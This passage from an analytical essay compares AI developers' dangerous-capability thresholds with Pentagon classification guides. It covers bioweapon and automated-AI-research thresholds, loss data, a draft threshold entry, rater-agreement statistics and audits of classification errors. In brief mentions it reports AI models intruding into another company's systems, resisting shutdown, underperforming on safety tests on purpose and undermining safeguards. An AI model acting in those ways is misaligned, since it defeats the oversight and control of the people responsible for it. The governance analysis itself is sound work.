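The phrase "serious potential for catastrophic damages" leaves open two more judgements, how likely a disaster must be and how large. The only guide to size is the policy's footnote on catastrophic risk, which gives existential threats and global destabilisation as examples. Few known chemical weapons would meet that standard, since even an attack that killed hundreds of people would not destabilise the world. But the threshold expressly includes chemical weapons made by people with modest training, so Anthropic may well mean "catastrophic" in a looser sense here.

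The policy first gives a reason for its novel weapons threshold. Anthropic believes that scarce human expertise is currently the main barrier to developing these weapons, so it is concerned about a model that can replace that expertise. The policy then turns this concern into a test of whether a well-resourced team could use the model for the whole job, from design to deployment, instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have needed. This serves much the same purpose as the "value" statement in a Pentagon guide.

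Four footnotes then narrow the test:

- **Harm:** The weapons in question could cause events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse.
- **Team:** A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading international programmes. Anthropic is thinking of teams that are realistic for real-world attackers.
- **Baseline:** "Otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
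- **Specialists:** A "small number" could mean hundreds.

COVID-19 is a useful comparison because its effects are documented, so evaluators can compare an imagined attack against them. They still have to choose which effects to count. A disease that killed few people but closed schools and borders for a year would match some of the pandemic's effects and not others.

The fixed baseline probably does the most to keep the test stable. If the baseline moved, every improvement in publicly available AI would make the next model look less dangerous, because attackers could already get similar help elsewhere. A company could then release a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and never find significant uplift. Anthropic's baseline prevents this by fixing the comparison at 2023. OpenAI's 2021 baseline is stricter because it predates the public release of ChatGPT. A model that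 gave a novice only as much help as the best chatbots of 2023 would show no gain against Anthropic's baseline but could show some against OpenAI's.

Three of the four footnotes give examples rather than definitions. A team with $900,000, or a skill shared by 2,000 specialists, doesn't match the examples but could still fall within the threshold. Under the Pentagon's manual, a guide's author could not leave such a case undecided. The looseness seems reasonable for Anthropic, because a team with slightly less money is almost as dangerous.

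This threshold's precision also has a drawback. Suppose a model could replace the specialist at every stage except one. The team would still have to recruit someone, so the model would fall short on a literal reading of "end-to-end", even though it had removed most of the barrier. Anthropic's general statement of purpose gives an evaluator some grounds for treating the threshold as crossed anyway.

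The two thresholds also leave a gap. One covers people with basic training who make known weapons, and the other covers well-resourced teams that make novel ones. A well-resourced team that uses a model to reproduce a known weapon does not clearly fit either. The omission may be deliberate, since such a team might manage without AI. OpenAI's Tier 1 explicitly covers part of this case by including models that lower barriers for experts, so readers can see what the company decided, whether or not they agree with it.

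OpenAI's High threshold has a different gap, because it specifies a baseline and a type of user but no minimum scale of harm. Creating any known biological or chemical threat would therefore seem to meet it. OpenAI indicates how serious the harm could be in a neighbouring column, which describes the associated risk as more frequent attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups. Evaluators can use this column, like the "damage" statement in a guide, to understand what the threshold is for. The column also suggests that OpenAI is worried about how often attacks happen as well as how bad a single one could be.

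### What each framework covers and leaves out

Companies differ at least as much in the dangers they choose to rate as in how they word the thresholds.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical | Critical and tracked levels |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under research | Included with chemical and biological weapons |
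| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High and Critical | Critical level |
| Manipulation of people | No threshold | Outside the Preparedness Framework; exploratory in the other | Critical level |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | High and Critical | Critical levels |
| Models escaping or undermining control | Threshold for misaligned systems | Mostly under research or exploratory | Tracked level for stealth and awareness of its situation |

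Cybersecurity shows how much the choice matters. OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026 because it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in this area. An Anthropic model with the same hacking skills and no other dangerous abilities would cross no threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy's table. Anthropic does not treat the table as complete. Its Risk Reports must cover at least the threats in the table and can add others, and its rules for users deal with some harms separately. But the policy has no threshold for hacking, so outsiders cannot learn from it in advance what hacking abilities Anthropic would consider dangerous enough to need stronger protection.

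OpenAI publishes the criteria it uses to decide which dangers to rate. A danger must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be "net new", meaning people could not have caused the same harm at the same scale or cost with, for example, the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria resemble the checks that a classification guide's author makes before drafting, and the "net new" test is close to the Pentagon's survey of what others already know.

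The measurability criterion is the most debatable of the five, because a danger that is hard to test may be just as real as one that is easy to test. A classification guide, by contrast, can sensibly leave out a fact that nobody can keep secret. OpenAI partly addresses the concern about hard-to-test dangers by keeping a second list, called Research Categories, for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria. It includes deliberate underperformance on safety tests and the ability to undermine safeguards.

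Companies disagree most openly about manipulation. OpenAI's first framework set a Critical threshold for a model persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in 2025 because it did not fit the framework's new criteria, and now relies on measures such as restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating misuse. Mowshowitz found this reasoning unconvincing. He agreed that society has to deal with much of the problem but did not think this excused OpenAI from studying it.

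Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for manipulation in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted the definition, which covers models with "powerful manipulative capabilities" that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in "identified high stakes contexts". The definition includes no baseline, number of people or size of change, and is vaguer than either company's biological thresholds. The company told Axios that it had developed tests for these capabilities, including studies with human participants.

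This disagreement reflects different views of what a threshold can rate. OpenAI argues that the danger of an influence campaign depends heavily on how people use a model, so monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind treats persuasive power as measurable in the model itself. Both can be partly right, because a test can show that a model is persuasive in conversation but not whether someone will run a million such conversations before an election.

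Both classification rules and capability thresholds cover nuclear weapons. To write a specific threshold, a company would need to know which gaps in knowledge stop people from building a bomb. OpenAI notes that there are also physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. It adds that much of the relevant information is classified and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Secrecy may therefore protect the knowledge while making it harder for a company to recognise when a model has acquired it, and OpenAI's answer is to consult the government.

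Public thresholds may be vague partly for the same reason as unclassified guides. If a company published a detailed list of the biological tasks it feared most, an attacker could use it as a plan of work. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions, and may remove details that someone could use to cause harm. It may also remove trade secrets and private information. It must acknowledge each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. These rules cover the reports and don't explain why the thresholds use words like "significantly".

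OpenAI's published tiers also omit test scores. The company chooses in advance the levels of performance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but without seeing those levels, readers cannot tell how sensitive the signal is.

### Whether the wording constrains anyone

Some critics think the frameworks let companies do more or less what they want. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". The commentary expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones. It also pointed out that the framework said little about the tests themselves and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

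These critics' best evidence is what happens after a threshold is crossed. At Critical, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI also decides what those safeguards are. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for models that reach a critical level, but allows itself to proceed with less if it judges its security adequate, for example because rival companies protect similar models no better. It can also proceed if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. By contrast, when a classification guide marks a fact Secret, a derivative classifier can challenge the marking but may not lower it to Confidential because another agency protects similar facts less carefully.

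The wording of the thresholds is clear enough to decide extreme cases, so the claim that it permits almost anything goes too far. If a trial showed that novices could regularly make a known biological weapon with a model but never with the tools of 2021, OpenAI could not honestly place the model below High. If the model added nothing to those tools, OpenAI would have no grounds for placing it at High because of biological weapons. The wide range of cases in between requires judgement, and unfortunately the models that companies argue about will mostly fall in that range.

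The threshold for Critical cyber capability also had practical effects in 2026, even though it left "many" undefined. Eleven days after applying it to Astra as a precaution, OpenAI still had a significant number of the model's training and testing jobs on hold. A threshold that permitted anything would not have given OpenAI a reason to do this, although the company was also under pressure to act because another of its models had intruded into Hugging Face's systems.

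Companies reply that exact wording would be premature. When Anthropic explained its October 2024 changes, it argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or be stricter than the real threshold required. It dropped the sixfold safety buffer that its first policy had specified between current models and a threshold, because the science of testing could not support that figure. It hopes its recommendations will become more specific over time. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" while the science is young.

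The reply is persuasive for numbers that depend on forecasts. Nobody knows how many more attacks a given amount of uplift would cause, so a threshold of "12% more attacks" would only make a guess look precise. The Army's 2006 damage checklist gave a similar false impression of objectivity.

Much of what is missing from the thresholds does not depend on a forecast. On the day it writes the rule, a company can choose a baseline for comparison and give an example of help that does not count. Anthropic's own table shows this. Its threshold for novel weapons is better specified than its threshold for non-novel weapons, which has none of the four clarifications, even though there is much less experience with novel weapons.

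Anthropic may have seen little need to make the threshold more precise. The company already applies ASL-3 protections and has committed to maintaining or improving them, so the threshold's exact position now makes little difference at Anthropic. It matters more to other developers, because Anthropic also recommends the threshold to the whole industry, and a company without such protections would have to decide whether its model could "significantly help".

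Existing texts contain most of what a better version would need. Anthropic could reuse the 2023 baseline from its threshold for novel weapons. To define the amount of help, it could borrow OpenAI's Tier 2 example of accurate, detailed information similar to what a person would get from talking to an expert. It could also exclude the kind of help described in OpenAI's Tier 1, such as finding relevant scientific papers. Evaluators could still disagree about whether a model was as useful as an expert, but they would be making the same comparison.

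## A worked example: the threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to draft than its biological thresholds because part of it concerns how fast a company's models are improving, which no test of a single model can measure. Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold.

### The two tests

The threshold covers AI systems that could take over the work of large, leading research teams, or speed it up enormously, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples, but for now it assesses only AI research. It considers this field easier to assess, and faster AI research could by itself very quickly lead to every other threat in the policy.

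Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first, substitution, is met if its models could replace its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of 5. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that did all their work for $4 billion would qualify, and models that did it for $6 billion would not. The cost limit is generous, but because the models must replace the entire set, models that did everything except choose which projects to pursue would fall short.

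The second way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities that it would see without significant help from AI.
- Automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

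Doubling the rate means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, which together are equivalent to 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. A company that doubled its rate would therefore achieve roughly a 9 × 9 = 81-fold scale-up in one year. Someone who took "double" to mean 2 × 9 = 18-fold would set the threshold far too low.

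Anthropic warns that doubling progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, if computing power still grew only 3-fold, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated a similar multiple, about 2.5 to 3, then worked out how much faster researchers would have to work to achieve it. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra put the required speed-up at 4 to 9 times, then raised it to perhaps 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. These figures are rough, but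 they show that a survey in which researchers reported working twice as fast would be evidence against a doubling of progress.

### Three versions in five months

Anthropic has had a threshold for AI research since October 2024. It has rewritten the definition repeatedly, including three times in 2026:

| Version | What Anthropic compares progress with | What must follow if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
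| 3.0, February 2026 | AI progress from 2018 to 2024, with two years compressed into one | Nothing stated |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The rate it would expect without significant AI contributions | It "could lead to" greater acceleration |
| 3.4, July 2026 | That expected rate, and also the fastest it has observed without such contributions over at least three model generations | It "seems likely to lead to" greater acceleration |

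The February version had a fixed historical baseline but no substitution test or condition about causes. Anthropic added both in April and replaced the historical baseline with an estimate of how fast it would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. In July it kept the estimate and added a historical rate.

The July change settled how the threshold applies when AI only keeps progress steady. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index. Ideas then become harder to find, so the gain would fall to 5 points without AI tools but stays at 10 with them. Under the April wording, the company has doubled the rate it would otherwise expect. The July wording also requires it to double its fastest earlier rate, to 20 points a year, so it falls well short.

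Anthropic explains that in such a case there could be a strong argument that progress will continue at the same pace. If other obstacles keep cancelling out the gains from AI, progress does not accelerate. The threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better models speed up the work of building still better ones. Anthropic concedes that this has been difficult to define in practice. The drawback of the July wording is that a company could rely on AI for half its progress and still be below the threshold, although Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned systems might cover the dangers of that reliance.

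The July wording also leaves unclear whether the fastest rate "we've observed" refers to Anthropic's models or the whole industry's. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A blogger's long-running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), argues that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one only in late 2025. On that account, Anthropic has roughly doubled its own earlier rate but is improving only somewhat faster than OpenAI has since 2024. It could therefore meet the threshold if the baseline is its own history but not if it is the industry's.

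### Applying the test to OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which records how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure is called loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers.

Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. The researchers fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that point and about 0.156 per year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

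This looks like far more than a doubling, and it bears on the first condition because it compares a recent rate with an earlier one that spans several generations of models. However, the new rate had lasted less than a year, and Anthropic's test does not measure loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

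The opposite mismatch also occurs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has been trying to explain why OpenAI's model loss departs from its earlier trend when two indices of capability do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output.

A sevenfold change in the slope also doesn't mean sevenfold progress. Suppose the old slope matched Anthropic's example of a 9-fold scale-up each year, and each 9-fold scale-up lowered loss by the same amount. A slope seven times as steep would then require a scale-up of 9 to the seventh power, or nearly 5 million-fold, in a single year. That is hard to believe, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Without knowing which, nobody can convert the loss figures into the units of Anthropic's test.

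The data also come from OpenAI, so they could show that OpenAI is accelerating, but the threshold governs safeguards at Anthropic. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, which solves this problem but not the others.

Even a perfect measure of speed would not show what caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that does not involve automation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and drew on unused computing power. The old rate would then have been unusually slow, and the new one would last only until the backlog ran out. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it. If it is right, OpenAI's figures would fail the conditions on cause and on further acceleration, no matter how steeply they rise.

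The sevenfold figure is therefore a good reason to begin an assessment, but it could not justify a determination in either direction.

### What Anthropic has determined

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, concluded that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic's report cited a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

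By the second report, in August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic turned to measures of its overall pace and told the public that AI was accelerating its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 but called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher.

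METR had access to the private version and calculated the factor as 1.97 from one set of its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

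METR also examined Anthropic's more recent progress, including unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

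The part that Anthropic let METR publish can be interpreted in other ways. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the points also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. If that fit is right, the continuing acceleration is below a factor of 2.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic statements that seem to conflict. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. In a securities filing on November 10, the company said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

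The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. There is a good case for counting expectations, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time a benchmark shows it, and safeguards triggered by the benchmark will arrive late. But as Zinner points out, the filing does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration that Anthropic expects, so outsiders cannot check the determination.

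The determination also reveals a gap in the policy. Other provisions, including a requirement for external review, apply to any model that "crosses the threshold". Because the determination concerns the company's rate of progress rather than a particular model, the policy does not make clear which models those provisions now cover.

### A draft entry

The entry below is an illustration that Anthropic has not adopted. Several of its details are invented, including the October 2025 cut-off, the share of one half and the review dates. The two ways of meeting the threshold have separate columns because the Pentagon's drafting rules call for a separate entry for each case.

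| | Substitution | Doubled progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Element** | Anthropic's models can do all the work of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Automation has doubled, or will double, the rate at which Anthropic's models improve |
| **Level** | Crossed: the safeguards for automated research apply to all AI development at the company, whichever model staff are using | The same |
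| **Reason** | Research that needs no researchers could bring on the policy's other threats very quickly | Each improvement could speed up the next, with the same result |
| **Evidence that suffices** | A three-month trial in which models carry out the work of every research team within the cost limit | Twelve months of progress, on an index chosen beforehand, at double the fastest rate over any three Anthropic model generations before October 2025, with automation plausibly causing at least half the increase; or a written forecast of the same, with models, rates and dates |
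| **Evidence that does not** | Benchmark scores; success on selected projects | Pretraining loss alone; another company's data; the amount of code that staff produce; staff surveys |
| **Exclusions** | Models that leave any team's essential work to people | Steady or slowing progress, even if it would be slower without AI; acceleration that extra staff or computing power explains |
| **Owner** | Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer |
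| **Review date** | March 31, 2027, or before large-scale autonomous research begins with a new model, if sooner | March 31, 2027, or when the company trains its next model generation, if sooner |

The row for evidence that does not suffice covers arguments that people have already made. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding tools alone have more than doubled what individual researchers achieve. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, the threshold requires a much larger gain in productivity than a doubling.

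Excluding loss also has a practical advantage. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's concerns, notes that a limit based on loss alone would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning. They could then keep making more capable models without approaching the limit.

The company has to choose its index beforehand because the result can depend on the choice. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, while the fourth fitted a single straight line. A company free to choose afterwards could find support for either answer.

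The draft sets a stricter standard for forecasts than Anthropic's policy does. Anthropic may well have internal forecasts that meet this standard, but the statement in its November filing would not meet it by itself. The draft has no rule for cases where the estimated rate ranges from well below 2 to well above it, as METR's does. The right response depends on which error would be worse, so the company would have to decide that separately.

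### Testing the entry before issuing it

Someone who writes an entry knows what it is supposed to mean, so they can easily miss that it is unclear. A simple check is to give the entry and short descriptions of cases to two other people, and have each decide alone whether the company has crossed the threshold. Some cases should be easy and others close to the line. Some can come from real evidence, such as the figures from July.

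Suppose that two raters judge 20 cases under the entry for doubled progress, with these invented results:

| | Second rater: crossed | Second rater: not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater: crossed** | 6 | 3 |
| **First rater: not crossed** | 3 | 8 |

The raters agree on 6 + 8 = 14 of the 20 cases, or 70%. This sounds respectable, but two people who answered at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, removes the agreement to be expected by chance:

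1. Each rater answers "crossed" in 9 cases out of 20, or 45%, and "not crossed" in 55%.
2. If their answers were unrelated, both would answer "crossed" in 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of cases, and both "not crossed" in 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25%. Chance agreement is the sum, 50.5%.
3. The raters beat chance by 70 − 50.5 = 19.5 percentage points. Perfect agreement would beat it by 100 − 50.5 = 49.5 points.
4. Kappa is 19.5 ÷ 49.5, or about 0.39.

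A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. These raters' kappa is only about 0.4, which is poor for a rule that could lead a company to reorganise its research.

A test made up mostly of easy cases can make a vague entry look clear. If the raters had agreed on one "crossed" and 17 "not crossed", and each had marked one other case "crossed" that the other marked "not crossed", they would have agreed 90% of the time. But kappa would be only 0.44, because two people who nearly always answer "not crossed" will often agree by chance.

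Twenty cases are also too few for a precise score. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.39 runs from about zero to 0.80. The six disputed cases are more useful than the number, because the author can ask both raters which words led them to their answers. Suppose the disputes come in three pairs:

- **A jump followed by a gentler slope.** In two cases, scores leap when a larger model arrives and then rise 1.6 times as fast as before. The first rater includes the leap and finds a doubling, while the second leaves it out. The author could add that a one-off jump does not count towards the rate, since the threshold is about acceleration that feeds on itself.
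- **A change of cause.** In two cases, a new training method started the acceleration and AI tools later sustained it. Only the second rater attributes the increase to automation. Anthropic described its own position in August in similar terms. The author could specify that the cause in question is whatever sustains the faster rate now.
- **Unreleased models.** In one case only the internal models are improving twice as fast, and in the other only the released ones are. The first rater counts released models and the second counts internal ones, so they disagree both times. The author could specify that the measure uses the most capable model at each date, released or not.

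The author then needs new cases, and preferably new raters, because the first pair have learned what the author meant. If the second pair also each answer "crossed" nine times but disagree on only two cases, agreement rises to 90% and kappa to about 0.80.

A high kappa shows only that raters apply the wording in the same way. Raters might agree perfectly on an entry that read "crossed if pretraining loss falls twice as fast as before", but it would measure the wrong thing. The author therefore also has to check that the agreed answers fit the reason for the entry. If both raters confidently answer "crossed" for a company that has only bought more computers, the entry needs rewriting.

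## How guides go wrong in use

A trial with a few raters can show whether people read an entry the same way, but not whether they will look it up once the guide is in force. In fiscal year 2024, ISOO inspected an agency whose classification guide met the requirements. None of the employees the inspectors interviewed used the guide or even knew it existed.

Auditors have repeatedly checked guides and classified documents and found error rates that can look alarming. These rates often combine three kinds of failure: faulty markings, inconsistent levels, and secrecy that the harm standard does not justify. In Heron, the invented balloon project, maximum endurance is Confidential and launch times are unclassified. An analyst who marks the endurance Confidential but forgets to name a source makes a faulty marking. If another analyst marks the same figure Secret, the levels are inconsistent. If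 someone marks a launch time Confidential, the secrecy is unjustified.

Each failure can occur without the others. If every analyst wrongly marked launch times Confidential but filled in every label properly, an inspector who checked only markings and consistency would find nothing wrong. Likewise, a company applying capability thresholds can complete all its paperwork, treat every model alike and still misjudge what its models can do.

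### Faults in the guides

In fiscal 2024, ISOO reviewed nine guides line by line from the Department of Commerce, the Department of State and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Eight were deficient. Two did not name the right approving official or lacked a signature, two did not give a level for every item, and one did not properly specify when secrecy ends. Three gave no specific reasons or left the decision to the user. A missing signature matters much less than a missing level, and nine guides are too few to estimate a rate for the whole government.

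The Pentagon's inspector general, an official who audits the department from within, took a larger sample for the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Development and Maintenance of Department of Defense Security Classification* (2022). Of 50 guides chosen from 1,501, officials could not find three and had not properly cancelled four that they no longer needed. The auditors found these faults in the other 43:

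| What officials had failed to do | Guides, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| Check existing guidance for conflicts | 38 |
| Identify the classification level of information | 34 |
| Complete the training required before classifying | 34 |
| Give reasons for classification | 23 |
| Review and update the guide within five years | 20 |
| Say how long the secrecy lasts | 16 |
| Send a copy to the central repository | 15 |
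| Identify the proper approving official | 7 |
| Identify the items that need protection | 1 |

Failing to identify levels is probably the most serious fault, since a guide's main job is to supply them. The count does not distinguish a guide that lacks one level from one that lacks many.

The inspector general projected at least one error in every one of the department's 1,501 guides, which slightly overstates what a sample can establish. If the 50 guides examined were a simple random sample and all had faults, the true share could be as low as about 94% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is still nearly all of them. More importantly, the auditors examined the guides and not the documents that people had marked with them, so the result shows a high risk of wrong markings but not how often they occur.

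The same office had judged guides much more favorably nine years earlier. The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013) examined 254 guides on the central repository's website and found that they gave valid reasons for classification and consistently included instructions for ending it. Guides may have got worse, but the two reviews also differed in method. The 2022 auditors checked what officials had done, such as whether they had looked for conflicting guidance, as well as what the guides contained. The earlier reviewers saw only guides that someone had sent to the repository. These differences do not fully explain the gap, because anyone who read the 23 guides that gave no reasons for classification could have noticed the omission.

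Other departments had similar problems. CIGIE (2019), the council of federal inspectors general, summarised reviews from 13 agencies. Five of the inspectors general sampled a total of 472 guides. At four of those five agencies, most of the sampled guides lacked required elements, such as whom to contact about a marking that seems wrong.

### Errors in marked documents

For *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 111 documents from five offices that work directly for the Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon's inspector general examined 220 documents in 2013, and ISOO examined 161 at five agencies in fiscal 2024.

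| Review | Documents | With any marking error or discrepancy | With a questionable or wrong classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2006 | 111 | 84% | 26% |
| DoD Inspector General, 2013 | 220 | 70% | About 10% |
| ISOO, fiscal 2024 | 161 | 34% | No separate figure |

The fall from 84% to 34% is not good evidence of improvement, because the reviewers visited different organisations and used different checks. Four of the five agencies that ISOO inspected mainly used other agencies' secrets, and the inspectors struggled to find documents to review. One agency had reported creating hundreds of documents, but most turned out to be email replies or forwards.

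None of the three samples represents the government as a whole. GAO's comes closest to a complete count, since GAO apparently obtained every document that the five offices had classified over 21 months. Its figures describe those offices well but are weak evidence about the rest of the Pentagon.

Faulty markings make up most of the errors. GAO counted 213 marking errors, or nearly two per document. Of the documents it reviewed, 42% lacked required details about their sources, and 25% had improper declassification instructions. The most common error ISOO found was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. In the inspector general's sample, 52% of the documents had a fault in the block of text that identifies who classified them and on what authority. Every email the inspector general's team reviewed had a marking or classification error.

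A marking that omits its source may still have the right level, but a wrong level is harder to correct because a reader who doubts it cannot find out who made the decision or which guide supports it. An improper end date can keep information secret after the reason for secrecy has passed, or release it too soon.

### Whether people agree on levels

More than 60% of the derivative classifiers whom the DoD Inspector General questioned in 2013 had seen similar information classified at different levels. This figure doesn't measure how many documents were inconsistent. Some of the differences may have been proper, since disclosing two similar facts can do different amounts of damage.

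In ten cases, GAO analysts questioned why similar information in a single document had been treated differently. Agencies can also disagree about a whole document. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, it is not unusual for the State Department to approve a document for release and for the CIA to insist that it stay secret.

Two GAO analysts independently assessed each of the 111 documents with a 16-item checklist, and a third settled any differences. The first two agreed on more than 90% of the items.

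As with the invented ratings of Anthropic's threshold, some of this agreement would occur by chance. GAO did not publish a kappa, the statistic that corrects for this, but its other figures allow a rough estimate:

1. Twelve or 13 of the 16 items applied to each document, so the analysts made roughly 1,400 pairs of judgements.
2. If each of the 213 marking errors corresponded to one item, about 15% of the items were faulty.
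3. Two analysts who each marked a random 15% of items as faulty would agree on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of them.
4. Agreement of 90% gives a kappa of (90 − 74.5) ÷ (100 − 74.5), or about 0.61.

A kappa of 0.61 is respectable, but the checklist covered procedures and required markings, and the analysts had passed the same online course in how to mark documents. Agreeing that a source is missing is much easier than agreeing that a disclosure would cause "serious damage". Testing the harm standard would mean having two officials separately choose a level for the same fact.

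### How much secrecy is unjustified

People often claim that between 50% and 90% of classified information is overclassified. One source for the lower figure is the Pentagon's deputy under secretary for counterintelligence and security, who told a 2004 congressional hearing that perhaps 50% of information was overclassified, according to GAO. She was well placed to judge, but she was estimating rather than reporting a count. Her estimate also included information classified at too high a level, such as Top Secret material that should have been Secret.

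None of the document reviews produced a figure near 90%. GAO questioned the classification of 26% of its sample, and the inspector general found that 23 of 220 documents, about 10%, were misclassified or overclassified. If the true rate were 50%, a sample of that size would be very unlikely to show 10% by chance alone.

Differences in definition could explain part of the gap. The inspector general used a working definition from ISOO, under which information is overclassified if it fails one of the conditions for being classified at all. A fact marked Top Secret that should be Secret would not count as overclassified, though it might count as misclassified. The official who testified in 2004 included such cases in her estimate. She also estimated a share of information, whereas the reviewers counted documents, so a long report with one needlessly classified paragraph counted the same as a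 report that should have been entirely public.

GAO came closest to testing whether the secrecy was justified. Its analysts compared each document's stated reasons for classification with its contents and searched official websites to see whether the government had treated the same information as unclassified. They questioned the classification of 29 documents and asked the offices to respond.

Three of the five offices replied, covering 17 of the 29 documents. GAO had doubted the need to classify everything marked Confidential or Secret in 13 of these. The offices agreed that the information in five was unclassified and that a sixth document should drop from Secret to Confidential. They gave no opinion on three more.

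The offices therefore conceded a mistake in six of the 111 documents, or about 5%. That is a minimum for those five offices, because nobody defended the 12 documents that drew no reply. The true share could even exceed the 26% that GAO questioned, since an outside analyst can easily miss unnecessary classification in an unfamiliar subject.

The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* argues that the inspector general's 2013 review measured the wrong thing because it examined how officials classify information rather than what they classify and why. Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the federation, noted that overclassification had no generally accepted definition, which made procedure easier to count. He wanted the inspector general to withdraw the report and start again.

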